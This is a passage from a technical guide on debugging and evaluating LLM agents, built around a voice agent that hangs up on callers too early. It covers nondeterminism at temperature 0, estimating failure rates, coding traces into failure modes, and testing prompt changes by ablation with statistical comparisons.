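*T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the highest-scoring tokens are favored. In an example with four tokens, Hydari and Iqbal calculate that the top token has a probability of 64% at temperature 1 and 87% at 0.5. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software usually takes the token with the highest score.

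Running the same prompt at temperature 0 should give the same answer every time, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, gave 80 different answers when it was sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

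The differences start with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ equals 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) equals 0.1. A graphics chip can repeat the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and get exactly the same result, so the lab rejects the popular explanation that the differences arise because the chip's many cores finish in an unpredictable order.

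A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it splits up the sums. The exact scores for a request therefore depend on how busy the server is. The changes are tiny, but they can reverse the order of two tokens that are almost tied, and the model then generates every later token from a different text.

A company that runs its own model can fix this. When the researchers made the order of the sums independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers came out the same. The change also slowed processing. In a separate test on a smaller model, a batch of requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a later system, LLM-42, that enforces identical results only for the requests that need them. This would suit debugging, since replays could be exact while customers' requests ran at close to full speed.

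HOAi uses OpenAI's servers and has no such option. A developer in that position can keep the request text, the recorded tool results and the settings the same, as well as the model if the provider offers dated versions. Some providers also accept a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, but the probabilities still shift with the batch. OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result. Some models don't offer temperature 0, and Anthropic tells developers to leave temperature out of requests to Fable 5.2.

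Temperature 0 can also mislead where it is available. Suppose hanging up or staying on the line depends on one token, and the model hangs up 70% of the time at the production temperature. At temperature 0 it will hang up almost every time. A prompt change that lowers the probability to 55% will seem to do nothing, while one that lowers it from 51% to 49% will seem to fix the failure completely. Hydari and Iqbal recommend temperature-0 runs for narrower jobs, such as checking whether a code change has altered the agent's behaviour, and warn that these runs don't show how the agent will behave in production. To find out how often customers meet a failure, a developer has to measure it at the production settings.

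*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) suggests that numerical differences may also affect results above temperature 0, because they shift the token probabilities. This effect is probably small in most cases compared with the effect of sampling.

### Measuring the failure rate

Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that a developer who sees one failure may be unable to tell a genuine defect from a sampling artifact. The distinction matters less once the developer has a failure rate. If an agent hangs up on 5% of callers who say thank you, sampling decides which callers, but the 5% is still a defect. To measure the rate:

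1. Freeze the request. In HOAi's case this is the request that produced the endCall, and it already contains the result of the address look-up, so the re-run needs no live data. (An agent that has changed files or databases needs its whole state restored.)
2. Write down what counts as a failure before looking at any output. For HOAi the rule could be that a run fails if the output contains a request to call endCall. A few lines of code can check this, and differences in wording don't matter.
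3. Choose a number of runs, *K*, and complete them all at the production settings. Stopping at the first failure, or the first success, biases the result. Runs that end in a server error count as neither, but the report should include how many there were.
4. Report the number of failures, the number of runs and an interval for the rate.

The original failure doesn't count as one of the *K* runs. The developer picked this request because it had failed, so including that run would push the rate up.

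Suppose HOAi's request fails in 14 of 20 runs (an illustrative figure). The observed rate *p̂* is 70%, but 20 runs are few, and the true rate *p* could be quite different. The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin B. Wilson, contains every value of *p* that satisfies

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. In other words, it keeps every rate that would make the observed result reasonably unsurprising. Solving for *p* gives the two ends:

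[*p̂* + *z*²/2*K* ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*K* + *z*²/4*K*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*K*)

With *p̂* = 0.7 and *K* = 20, this is (0.796 ± 0.223)/1.192, or about 48% to 85%. The simpler textbook formula, *p̂* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*K*), gives 50% to 90%. When no run fails, the simpler formula gives an interval of exactly 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the failure can never happen. The Wilson interval for 0 failures in 20 runs is 0% to 16%.

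If the true failure rate is 70%, a single re-run will pass 30% of the time even if nothing has changed. Across the interval, that chance ranges from about 15% to 52%. Twenty runs are enough to distinguish a frequent failure from a rare one, but not to detect a modest improvement. With 70 failures in 100 runs, the interval would narrow to 60–78%.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and have the same failure rate. A cache that returns a stored answer violates the first assumption, since 20 copies of one answer amount to one run. A change to the model during the test violates the second. The result applies only to one frozen request, so it doesn't measure how many of HOAi's callers get cut off. A caller who says "Thanks, I have a question about my bill" produces a different request with its own failure rate.

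### When the failure will not recur

Lai advises that if the re-run doesn't match what happened in production, something in the environment is different and the developer should investigate that first. This is good advice after a batch of runs but too strong after one, because a single run may differ through sampling alone. Rarer failures take more runs to reproduce. If a failure occurs in 5% of runs, 20 runs will show no failure 36% of the time, and a developer needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

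If the failure still doesn't appear, the next step is to compare the two requests line by line, along with the model named in the response, the token counts, the effort level and the account. The re-run should also use the same version of the harness. Teams often test a slightly different product from the one their customers use, which is one reason Anthropic could not at first reproduce the problems described in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

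Missing state is harder to spot because it leaves no mismatch between the saved request and the re-run. The harness may have added the date, a stored memory or a reminder after the logging code saved its copy. For a voice agent, the saved text may also contain a corrected transcript rather than the words the model first received. Logging the request just before it leaves the harness prevents most of these problems, but only for future failures.

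The developer can also look for similar traces. HOAi could search its log for every call in which the agent used endCall before the caller had asked for anything. One of the requests behind those calls may fail more reliably than the original, which would make it a better one to freeze. If the failures all occurred within a few hours and the requests have little in common, the provider may be at fault. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes such a case, in which one bug sent 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers during the worst hour. Anthropic has since fixed the bugs, so a developer who replays one of those requests today could match every setting and still not reproduce the failure.

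## Reading traces and sorting the failures into categories

To find out how many callers HOAi cuts off, and whether the agent makes other, more frequent mistakes that nobody has reported, someone has to read a sample of calls. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, set out a procedure for this, which they last revised in September 2026:

1. Gather a pool of roughly 100 diverse traces.
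2. Have a person who knows the domain read at least 30 of them and write a free note on the first thing that went wrong in each (open coding).
3. Group the notes into failure modes (axial coding) and count the traces in each.
4. Let an AI agent search the remaining traces for likely examples of the same failures, and accept or reject each suggestion by hand.
5. Stop when new traces no longer reveal failure modes or change the existing ones.

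An earlier version of the procedure, published in March 2026 as the *error-analysis* instructions for coding agents, had the user read all of the roughly 100 traces. The revision reduces the purely manual part to 30 traces.

Open coding and saturation (the stopping point in step 5) come from grounded theory, a method that the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss published in 1967. While studying how hospitals deal with dying patients, they built their categories from field notes, comparing each new note with the earlier ones. Most social scientists at the time started with a theory and collected data to test it. Axial coding came later, in a 1990 textbook by Strauss and Juliet Corbin. In their version, the researcher grouped codes into categories and also linked each category to the conditions that produced it and to its consequences. Developers leave out the linking, which makes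 sense because they can test causes by experiment, something a sociologist on a hospital ward mostly can't do.

### Choosing the traces

A search of HOAi's logs for early uses of endCall would return plenty of hang-ups, but few calls in which the agent promised something it couldn't do. A random sample can contain any kind of failure, in rough proportion to how often it happens. But most of the sampled calls will be uneventful, and a small sample can miss rare failures.

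*AI Evals* lists several ways to choose which traces to read. A developer can cluster the traces by content and take some from each cluster, look at extreme cases such as very long calls, use a classifier to flag likely failures, or start from negative feedback. A classifier's selection over-represents the problems it can already detect. Negative feedback misses users who don't complain, and at HOAi these probably include most people who get cut off and ring again. Husain and Shankar recommend clustering for the first pool, with some random traces in every batch.

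A deliberately diverse pool is good for discovering failures, but it distorts their frequency. Suppose that after-hours calls make up 10% of HOAi's traffic but half of the pool, and that the agent hangs up too early in 40% of them and in 10% of other calls (illustrative figures). A count over the pool gives 25%, but the rate across all callers is

0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10% = 13%.

In general, the developer multiplies the rate in each group by that group's share of traffic and adds the results. This works only if the team recorded how it chose the pool.

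Teams also have to decide what counts as one trace. The phone-support chatbot in Langfuse's guide had 505 traces in 478 sessions, so it hardly mattered whether the team counted traces or sessions. But if the logging software starts a new trace for every turn of a long conversation, one bad conversation could count as ten failures. If a product has no users yet, the team can test it on invented requests, which show how it can fail but not how often it will.

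### Writing the notes

A note should be specific enough to use later without reopening the trace. Lenny's Newsletter describes terse notes as a common mistake. "Bad ending" could mean a rude farewell, a hang-up or a call that dragged on. A clearer note would record what happened: "Caller gave the address and said thank you, agent said goodbye and hung up, caller never said why they rang."

The longer note also leaves out the cause, in line with Husain and Shankar's advice to postpone root causes. They find that people who do this write better notes and get through more data. Leaving out the cause also protects the later tests. A note such as "prompt rule about thanks is too broad" would put Lai's untested explanation into the data, and each similar call would then seem to confirm it. Problems that aren't the model's fault do belong in the notes, because they still affect the user. *AI Evals*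 gives the example of a support agent that tells a customer an order has shipped but can't provide the tracking link because it has no feature for fetching it.

Husain and Shankar suggest starting with only the first failure in each trace, because early mistakes cause later ones. If HOAi's agent looks up the wrong address, everything it then says about the property may be wrong, and a reader who notes every wrong statement will count one mistake several times. But the rule makes late failures look rarer than they are. A call in which the agent gets the address wrong and later hangs up too early counts only as a wrong address, so hang-ups will seem to increase once the team fixes the address problem. The rule also works only if the reader can tell which failure came first, and experts often disagreed about which steps were to blame in a study by In and colleagues.

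*Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026), a study of agents that search software for security vulnerabilities, merged related evidence within each category so that an error and its consequences counted once. Husain and Shankar also allow readers to tag every independent failure if they have the time. A reasonable compromise is to use the first-failure rule while discovering categories and drop it when counting failures.

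When an application always goes through the same stages, it can help to count failures by stage. *AI Evals* describes a table whose rows give the last stage that worked and whose columns give the stage that failed. In its example, 12 failures fall between writing a database query and running it, and only 2 between choosing a tool and planning a calendar entry. That is a reason to look at the queries first, but the table should also include the number of attempts. If the agent ran 600 queries and planned 4 calendar entries, calendar planning would have the higher failure rate. For a research agent, *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 2* suggests reading the output of every step and counting which step most often does materially worse than a person would.

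### From notes to a counted table

Husain (2025), in *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, describes how the team at Nurture Boss reviewed conversations with its apartment-leasing assistant. According to *How to Master AI Evals*, the assistant handles listings and appointments by voice, text and chat. The team built a simple viewer, wrote open-ended notes on the conversations and began to see patterns after a few dozen. The main themes were conversation flow, handoffs to humans and rescheduling.

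The same exercise at HOAi might produce notes like these. The notes and all the numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Note from open coding | Failure mode after grouping |
|---|---|
| Caller said thank you after the address look-up, agent said goodbye and hung up | Hung up before hearing the request |
| Caller said "okay, thanks" while the agent was talking, agent ended the call | Hung up before hearing the request |
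| Caller said 40 Elm Court, agent looked up 14 Elm Court | Looked up the wrong address |
| Agent asked for the address again after the caller had given it | Asked for the address twice |
| Agent promised a call back today but had no tool to arrange one | Promised something it couldn't do |

Husain and Shankar allow a model to propose a first version of this grouping once a person has coded 30 to 50 traces. The person should then check it, because a model might put the third and fourth notes together under "address problems", although one is probably about hearing or copying a number and the other about keeping track of the conversation. *AI Evals* warns that a model may similarly merge "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" into "login issues", even though they need different fixes.

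Each failure mode then needs a yes-or-no definition. Strick van Linschoten (2025), in *Error analysis to find failure modes*, notes from Husain and Shankar's course, explains that it is too easy to leave the meaning of grades from 1 to 5 unclear. For the hang-ups, the definition could be that the agent called endCall before the caller had stated a request or said there wasn't one.

Once the definitions are settled, the team goes back over a random sample of 100 calls and marks each failure mode as present or absent in each call. It also records whether the agent dealt with the caller's request.

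| Failure mode | All 100 calls | 30 calls with the request not dealt with | 70 calls with the request dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for the address twice | 24 | 8 (27%) | 16 (23%) |
| Hung up before hearing the request | 12 | 12 (40%) | 0 |
| Looked up the wrong address | 9 | 7 (23%) | 2 (3%) |
| Promised something it couldn't do | 6 | 5 (17%) | 1 (1%) |

The repeated question is the most common failure. It is an annoyance worth fixing, but it occurs almost as often in calls that went well, so fixing it would probably turn few bad calls into good ones. Hang-ups are half as common, but each one ended the call before the agent could help. Because the sample is random, the team can also estimate how common hang-ups are among all calls. For 12 in 100, the Wilson interval is about 7% to 20%.

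### When to stop reading

Reviewers usually stop at theoretical saturation, when new traces no longer reveal new failure modes or change the definitions of old ones. In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) recommend reviewing at least 100 traces and continuing as long as there is something to learn. The number 100 has no special justification. Strick van Linschoten reports that Husain called it a magic number to get people started.

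If a share *q* of all traces contained an undiscovered failure mode, a team that read another *k* random traces would have a (1 − *q*)^*k* chance of finding nothing new. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit for *q* of roughly 3/*k*. So after 30 traces with nothing new, undiscovered failures could still affect up to about 10% of traces, and after 100, up to about 3%. For a company that takes 10,000 calls a month, 3% is 300 calls. Saturation therefore means that the team has probably found the common failures. Rare but serious ones need a targeted search.

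The traces for this check have to be chosen at random. In step 4, an agent looks for more examples of failures the person has already described, so it will mostly find those. If the check uses those traces, the list can look complete even when the log contains other kinds of failure.

### One coder or several

For most small and medium-sized companies, Husain and Shankar recommend a single domain expert, whom they call a "benevolent dictator". The expert could be a lawyer for a legal product or, at HOAi, someone who has managed homeowners' associations. One person settles every question immediately and applies the same standard throughout. The drawback is that nobody finds out where the definitions are unclear, because the expert never has to explain them.

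When two people code the same traces, the share of labels on which they agree can be misleading. If a failure is rare, two people who hardly look at the traces will agree most of the time by marking nearly all of them as fine. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each coder kept the same proportion of yes and no labels but handed them out at random. Suppose two people at HOAi label 100 calls for early hang-ups (again with illustrative numbers):

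| | Coder B: hang-up | Coder B: no hang-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: hang-up | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Coder A: no hang-up | 6 | 80 | 86 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

They agree on 90 calls, so *p*ₒ is 0.90. By chance they would both say yes in 0.14 × 0.16 of the calls and both say no in 0.86 × 0.84, so *p*ₑ is about 0.745. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. This is a fairer measure of their agreement than 90%, since at least one of them saw a hang-up in 20 calls and they agreed on only 10 of those. If the failure occurred in half of all calls, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

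The coders have to work separately before they compare notes, or kappa will measure agreement they reached through discussion. For *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, two of the researchers independently labelled every turn in 20 pilot traces and reached a kappa of 0.81 before they reconciled their differences. *AI Evals* suggests going through the disputed cases to find which part of the definition caused the disagreement, adding a rule or an example, and labelling the affected traces again. If the two still disagree, a domain expert decides and records the reason.

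In the HOAi example, the six calls that only coder B marked might be ones where the caller had begun a sentence before the line went dead. The coders would then have to clarify in the definition whether an unfinished request counts. A high kappa shows only that the coders apply a definition consistently, which they can do even if they share the same misunderstanding of the product.

### The MAST taxonomy

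Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, applied grounded theory on a larger scale. They took seven frameworks in which several agents work together, ran them on more than 200 tasks and had six expert annotators examine the results. The annotators coded 150 traces without fixed categories and compared their notes until they had a draft list of failures. Several of them then labelled small batches of traces independently with the draft. Agreement was weak at first, so they split, merged and redefined categories before trying again, and ended with a kappa of 0.88. The result, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups:

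| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Specification and system design | Disobeying the task specification, disobeying the role specification, repeating steps, losing conversation history, not recognising when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Resetting the conversation, failing to ask for clarification, derailing from the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, acting against one's own reasoning |
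| Task verification | Stopping prematurely, verifying incompletely or not at all, verifying incorrectly |

The agreement score of 0.88 is high for categories this abstract, but the people who reached it had written the definitions together. A new team working only from the published text would probably agree less.

The conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* comes with more than 1,600 annotated traces. That was far too many to label by hand, so the researchers used a model after checking it against human labels. The model matched 94% of the human labels, with a kappa of 0.77. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 74%, which is what two annotators would get if each marked a failure mode as present about 15% of the time. Most failure modes are absent from most traces, so the 94% consists largely of easy agreement that a failure mode is absent.

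A team could save time by starting with MAST's list, but the list would miss failures that couldn't occur in the systems it was based on. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that work for different people and keep their own private information, and some of the failure modes it describes have no counterpart in MAST. Three of MAST's modes, including lost conversation history, don't arise in teams of such agents because the agents never shared a history. HOAi's hang-ups fit under stopping prematurely, but the wrong addresses have no obvious place in MAST because it was not designed for an agent that listens to callers.

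Some lists also mix up failures with causes. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) compiled the list in *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* from research papers and companies' prompting guidelines rather than from one product's traces. It includes ambiguous instructions, conflicting instructions and missing context. These are good possible causes to test later, but a coder who used them to label traces would be deciding why the agent hung up before anyone had tested it. MAST mostly avoids this problem. *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (2026) classes it as work that organises patterns without interpreting them. The label "stopped prematurely" describes HOAi's call equally well whether the fault lay in the prompt, the reasoning setting or the speech recognition.

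### Why successful runs need coding too

Teams naturally read the traces that went wrong, but a weakness found in nearly all of them may be just as common in successful runs, so it may not be the cause. Cemri and colleagues report that verification failures are also frequent in runs that succeeded. Their comparison is small, since the percentages they give fit 10 successful and 20 failed runs for the framework ChatDev, and 12 successful and 18 failed runs for another, MetaGPT. With only 10 runs, one run changes the rate by 10 percentage points.

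*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's categories to both failed and successful runs of agents using three models. These are the shares of runs with incorrect verification, which means that an agent approved something erroneous:

| Model | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Incorrect verification appears in 94% of GPT-OSS-120B's failed runs and half of its successful ones, so a run can succeed despite it. Someone who read only the failed runs would miss this and might settle on incorrect verification as the explanation. The error is still more common in failures for all three models, and the researchers call it strongly predictive of failure. For Gemini 3 Flash, the gap between failed and successful runs is large enough to make it an obvious thing to investigate.

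Some of that gap probably comes from how the label is defined. The label applies almost automatically when an agent has approved a wrong final answer, but when the final answer is right, it can apply only to a mistake earlier in the run. Difficult tasks may also cause both bad checking and bad answers, in which case better checking would help less than the table suggests. To find out, a developer would have to change only the checking and run the tasks again.

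A category that is equally common in successful and failed traces is easier to interpret. In HOAi's illustrative table, the repeated question about the address would have looked like a leading problem if the team had coded only the 30 bad calls, where it appears 8 times, more often than wrong addresses. The 70 good calls show that callers usually get past it. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* coded obstacles only in its 67 unsuccessful traces. That is enough to rank the obstacles by frequency, but not to tell which ones successful agents also met and overcame.

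Coding successful traces as well as failures roughly doubles or triples the reading, depending on how often the application works. A team can reduce the reading by open coding mainly the failures and then checking the finished categories on a random sample of successes, which takes only a yes or no for each.

### When models do the coding

Shankar has built a skill for coding agents, called Error Discovery, that supports the division of labour in the 2026 procedure (Husain, 2026, *Automating Error Analysis*). The agent studies the data, builds a small app for reading it and uses clustering to choose a varied first sample. As the person writes notes, the agent updates the list of failure modes and checks earlier records for each new one. It also uses active learning, which means it picks the next traces based on what the person has labelled so far. The skill's instructions restrict it to interactive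 sessions with a person (ai-evals-course, *error-discovery*). Husain presents it as a way to make error analysis easier but doesn't compare it with reading random traces.

Husain and Shankar have a person review the first 30 traces by hand because an agent's early guesses can bias the person's judgement. Someone who has just read "the agent was polite and efficient" may not notice that the caller never got to speak. The reviewing agent may also lack the context to recognise a problem. In an example from *AI Evals*, users keep complaining about "lag" and a model files the complaints under general performance issues, so the team never sees how many people find the product slow.

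These arguments come from experience, and Husain and Shankar don't measure how much a person's notes change after seeing a model's. But there is evidence that models apply fine-grained categories inconsistently. In *MAESTRO* (2026), three extra judge models received the same final responses, correct answers and failure definitions, but disagreed about which kind of failure had occurred. They saw no traces, which would make diagnosis harder for anyone. On Who&When, models given whole logs also miss the faulty step much of the time.

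*Where Do the Tokens Go?* describes a use of models that other teams could copy. After the two people had coded the pilot traces, software labelled the turns in all 200. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, then compared the labels with the codebook and found that they systematically erred when an agent read source code to test a specific suspicion, often describing this as general reading. The researchers later froze the labels and had people audit them blind, on 200 randomly sampled turns and another 100 from the borderline between those two categories. The random turns give an overall error rate, and the borderline turns test the distinction most likely to be wrong.

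People's standards also change as they read traces. *AI Evals* calls this criteria drift, a term from research by Shankar and colleagues on how people grade model outputs. In one of its examples, a support agent passes refunds to a human, as the policy requires, and a reviewer realises only after several conversations how much this frustrates customers. At HOAi, a coder might at first accept any hang-up that follows a polite farewell, then decide after 20 calls that the agent should always ask whether there is anything else. Both standards are defensible, but the first 20 calls were labelled under the old one.

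Strick van Linschoten's notes describe drift as welcome because it means the coder understands the data better. But drift also distorts failure counts. If HOAi widens its definition of an early hang-up in March, the failure rate will rise that month even if the agent behaves as before. The team should date its definitions and relabel old traces whenever one changes. A model can help by finding the earlier calls that a new definition affects, as Error Discovery does.

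Disagreement with a model can itself cause drift. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), researchers examined where a model's labels differed from their own, and as a result tightened the human coding rules and corrected some reference labels, as well as changing the model's instructions. Large numbers of disagreements can reveal ambiguities that a small test sample doesn't. But if people recheck their labels only where the model disagrees, agreement will tend to rise even when the model is wrong, because nobody rechecks the cases where both made the same mistake. Adding some randomly chosen agreements to the review, without telling the reviewer which are which, would reduce the problem.

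### Cost, scale and bias

Strick van Linschoten says reading 100 traces takes about an hour, or 36 seconds each. That is plausible for short chats but far too little for an agent that worked for several hours. For long traces, *AI Evals* recommends reading what the user saw first, keeping tool outputs collapsed until they are needed, and concentrating on the earliest failure. Husain and Shankar say they have spent 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation in their projects, though they regard evaluation as part of development rather than a separate budget item. A company that finds its most damaging failure in the first 30 traces can fix it before reading more.

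A sample of 100 calls estimates how common a failure is about as precisely for a company that takes a million calls as for one that takes 10,000, because the width of the confidence interval depends almost entirely on the sample size. But a sample that small can easily miss rare failures, so a model that reads every call has a clear advantage in finding them over a person who reads 100. The model's suggestions can be wrong fairly often and still be useful if someone checks them. Samples also go out of date, so Husain and Shankar suggest a fresh review of at least 100 traces every two to four weeks in a typical cycle, with 10 to 20 a week in between, and another review after any major change or incident.

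Bias is harder to control when one person does all the coding. Someone who has just spent a day on hang-ups will notice hang-ups and may miss a wrong address. A colleague who codes 20 of the same calls without seeing the first coder's notes can catch some of this. The risk is greatest when the team compares calls from before and after a fix, because the person who wrote the fix will want it to have worked. HOAi could mix the two sets of calls and hide the dates and prompt versions until the coder has labelled them all.

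## Removing parts of the prompt to find which one matters

GPT-5.4 attributed HOAi's hang-ups to a few words in the system prompt. To check this by ablation, a developer deletes those words, sends the same request many times and sees how often the agent still hangs up.

Asking a model to predict the effect of changing its prompt is a poor substitute for making the change. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models whether edits to a prompt would change their answers, then made the edits and checked. In one case, they added a short misleading statement to a school maths problem. GPT-5.5's answer changed from the correct 623 to 622 in 9 of 10 trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's did in all 10. Both models had predicted that their answer would stay the same. In another task in the benchmark, models predict which part of a prompt would affect the output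 most if removed, and the researchers find the right answer by removing each part in turn.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the failing request, the settings and the rule for what counts as a failure.
2. Divide the prompt into parts that could each be a cause, such as single rules, examples, tool descriptions or retrieved documents.
3. Create one arm with the original prompt and one for each suspected part, with only that part removed.
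4. Choose the number of runs per arm in advance, then run all the arms over the same period in random order.
5. Compare each arm's failure rate with the original's.

The amount of text deleted affects what the test can show. The sentence GPT-5.4 pointed to gives three triggers for ending a call, and only one, "thanks you and has no more questions", is about thanks. If HOAi deleted the whole sentence, the agent might hang up less often only because it no longer had an instruction to end calls. Deleting just the seven words about thanks leaves a grammatical sentence with two working triggers, so it is a better test of GPT-5.4's explanation.

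Step 4 uses a random order so that a change at the provider is unlikely to affect only one version of the prompt. If HOAi ran the original prompt in the morning and the edited one in the afternoon, a model update at noon could look like an effect of the deletion.

### What else a deletion changes

Deleting a clause also shortens the prompt, moves later text closer to the start and gives the remaining rules a larger share of the prompt. Any of these changes could affect the output. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that earlier Claude models were sometimes more likely to follow instructions near the end of their context than near the start. In OpenAI's *Seven tips for prompting voice agents with the Realtime API*, changing "inaudible" to "unintelligible" in a system prompt significantly improved how a voice model handled noisy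 audio. If replacing one word with a near-synonym can have that effect, a change in behaviour after a deletion might have little to do with the deleted rule's meaning.

Placebo replacement, which puts neutral text of similar length where the removed text was, helps to separate these explanations. HOAi could replace the clause about thanks with "says they have dialled the wrong number", which is also seven words long, fits the sentence and doesn't apply to this caller. If hang-ups fall about as much as they did after the deletion, the content of the original clause is probably responsible. If they fall after the deletion but not after the replacement, the length or layout of the prompt is a better explanation. *Identify, Classify, Act* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses similar variants, from outright removal to a neutral background sentence, to check whether an instruction inside a document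 affects a model's response.

No replacement is completely neutral. The wrong-number clause is still a reason to end a call, so it might make hanging up slightly more likely. Trying two different replacements is an easy safeguard. HOAi could also delete an unrelated clause of about the same length to see the effect of shortening the prompt alone.

### A worked example

Suppose HOAi runs four arms 100 times each. All the numbers are illustrative.

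| Arm | Hang-ups in 100 runs | Difference from original | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 70 | | |
| Suspected clause deleted | 8 | −62 points | −72 to −52 |
| Suspected clause replaced by neutral text | 10 | −60 points | −71 to −49 |
| Unrelated clause deleted | 68 | −2 points | −15 to +11 |

The intervals come from the standard error of a difference between two independent rates. For arms with *n* runs each and failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, it is

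SE = √([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*)

and the 95% interval is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 × SE. For the original and the deletion, SE is √((0.21 + 0.0736)/100), or 5.3 points, so the interval extends 10.4 points either side of 62.

This method assumes that the error in the difference follows a bell curve. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that such intervals are usually far too narrow when an eval has fewer than a few hundred data points. A safer method combines the Wilson intervals of the two arms, which here gives a reduction of 50 to 71 points. The choice of method doesn't matter here because the difference is so large, but it could when the effect is small or an arm has no failures.

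From these results, HOAi could conclude that the clause causes most of the hang-ups on this request and that GPT-5.4 had identified the right words. The placebo result makes prompt length an unlikely explanation. The remaining 8% of hang-ups must have another cause, possibly the other two triggers or the reasoning setting.

The results would not show how the model misapplied the clause. Lai thinks the model reacted to "thanks" and did not apply the second condition, but it may have wrongly classified the caller as having no more questions. HOAi could test this with another arm where the clause says only "has no more questions". If the rate stayed near 70%, the word "thanks" would not be triggering the hang-ups.

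The deletion might also be a bad fix. A caller who says "No, thank you, I have nothing else" no longer matches any of the triggers, so the agent might keep them on the line.

### How many runs a comparison needs

A developer who uses a 95% interval will conclude that two arms differ if the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors. When there is no real difference, this happens 5% of the time. To detect a real difference *δ* 80% of the time (80% power), *δ* has to be another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, because a normally distributed value lies above its mean minus 0.84 standard deviations 80% of the time. So *δ* must equal (1.96 + 0.84) × SE. Substituting the formula for SE and solving for *n* gives

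*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *δ*²

| Failure rates to tell apart | Runs needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 70% and 8% | 6 |
| 20% and 10% | 196 |
| 80% and 77% | 2,937 |

The formula is unreliable for numbers as small as 6, but 20 runs per arm would be plenty for an effect that large. Because *n* depends on the square of *δ*, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs. Judging small improvements by ablation therefore takes many more runs than finding a dominant cause.

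With 100 runs of each prompt version and an original rate of 70%, HOAi would reliably detect only drops of about 19 points or more. The result therefore rules out a large effect from the unrelated clause, but the clause could still raise or lower the rate by 10 points.

Many teams try to measure differences that are too small for their tests to detect, without knowing it. Basedash, which makes data-analysis software, wanted to know whether it could switch to a model that was 70% cheaper. The cheaper model scored 55.9% on the company's benchmark, and its usual model scored 63.1%. The team then calculated that the benchmark could detect only differences of about 10 points or more, so the 7.2-point gap could have been noise. Most of the prompt and tool-description edits that Basedash ships change the score by 1 to 3 points, which is also too little for the benchmark to detect.

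### Comparing prompts over many requests

When a team repeatedly runs the original and edited versions of one frozen request, the runs have no natural pairs, because no run of one version corresponds to a particular run of the other. If the team tests both prompts on the same set of calls, it can pair the results for each call. Some calls are difficult under either prompt, and comparing results call by call removes much of that variation.

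Suppose HOAi runs 200 different calls once with each prompt (illustrative numbers):

| | Edited prompt: hang-up | Edited prompt: no hang-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt: hang-up | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Original prompt: no hang-up | 4 | 156 | 160 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

McNemar's test uses only the 28 calls on which the prompts gave different results. If neither prompt were better, those calls should split about evenly. With *b* calls in one direction and *c* in the other, the test statistic is

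(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (24 − 4)² / 28 = 14.3

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so the edit almost certainly helped. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated would give only 8.0. When few calls differ between the two sets, an exact binomial calculation is safer than this approximation. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes a 0.46-point gap between two models on 10,042 questions that is significant by the approximation (*p* = 0.049) but not by the exact test (*p* = 0.054).

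For paired data, the bracket in the sample-size formula becomes

*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) − 2*ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *ρ* is the correlation between the two results for the same call. In the example *ρ* is 0.5, and telling 20% from 10% takes 102 calls instead of 196. In 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that a paired design needed a median of 2.15 times fewer questions.

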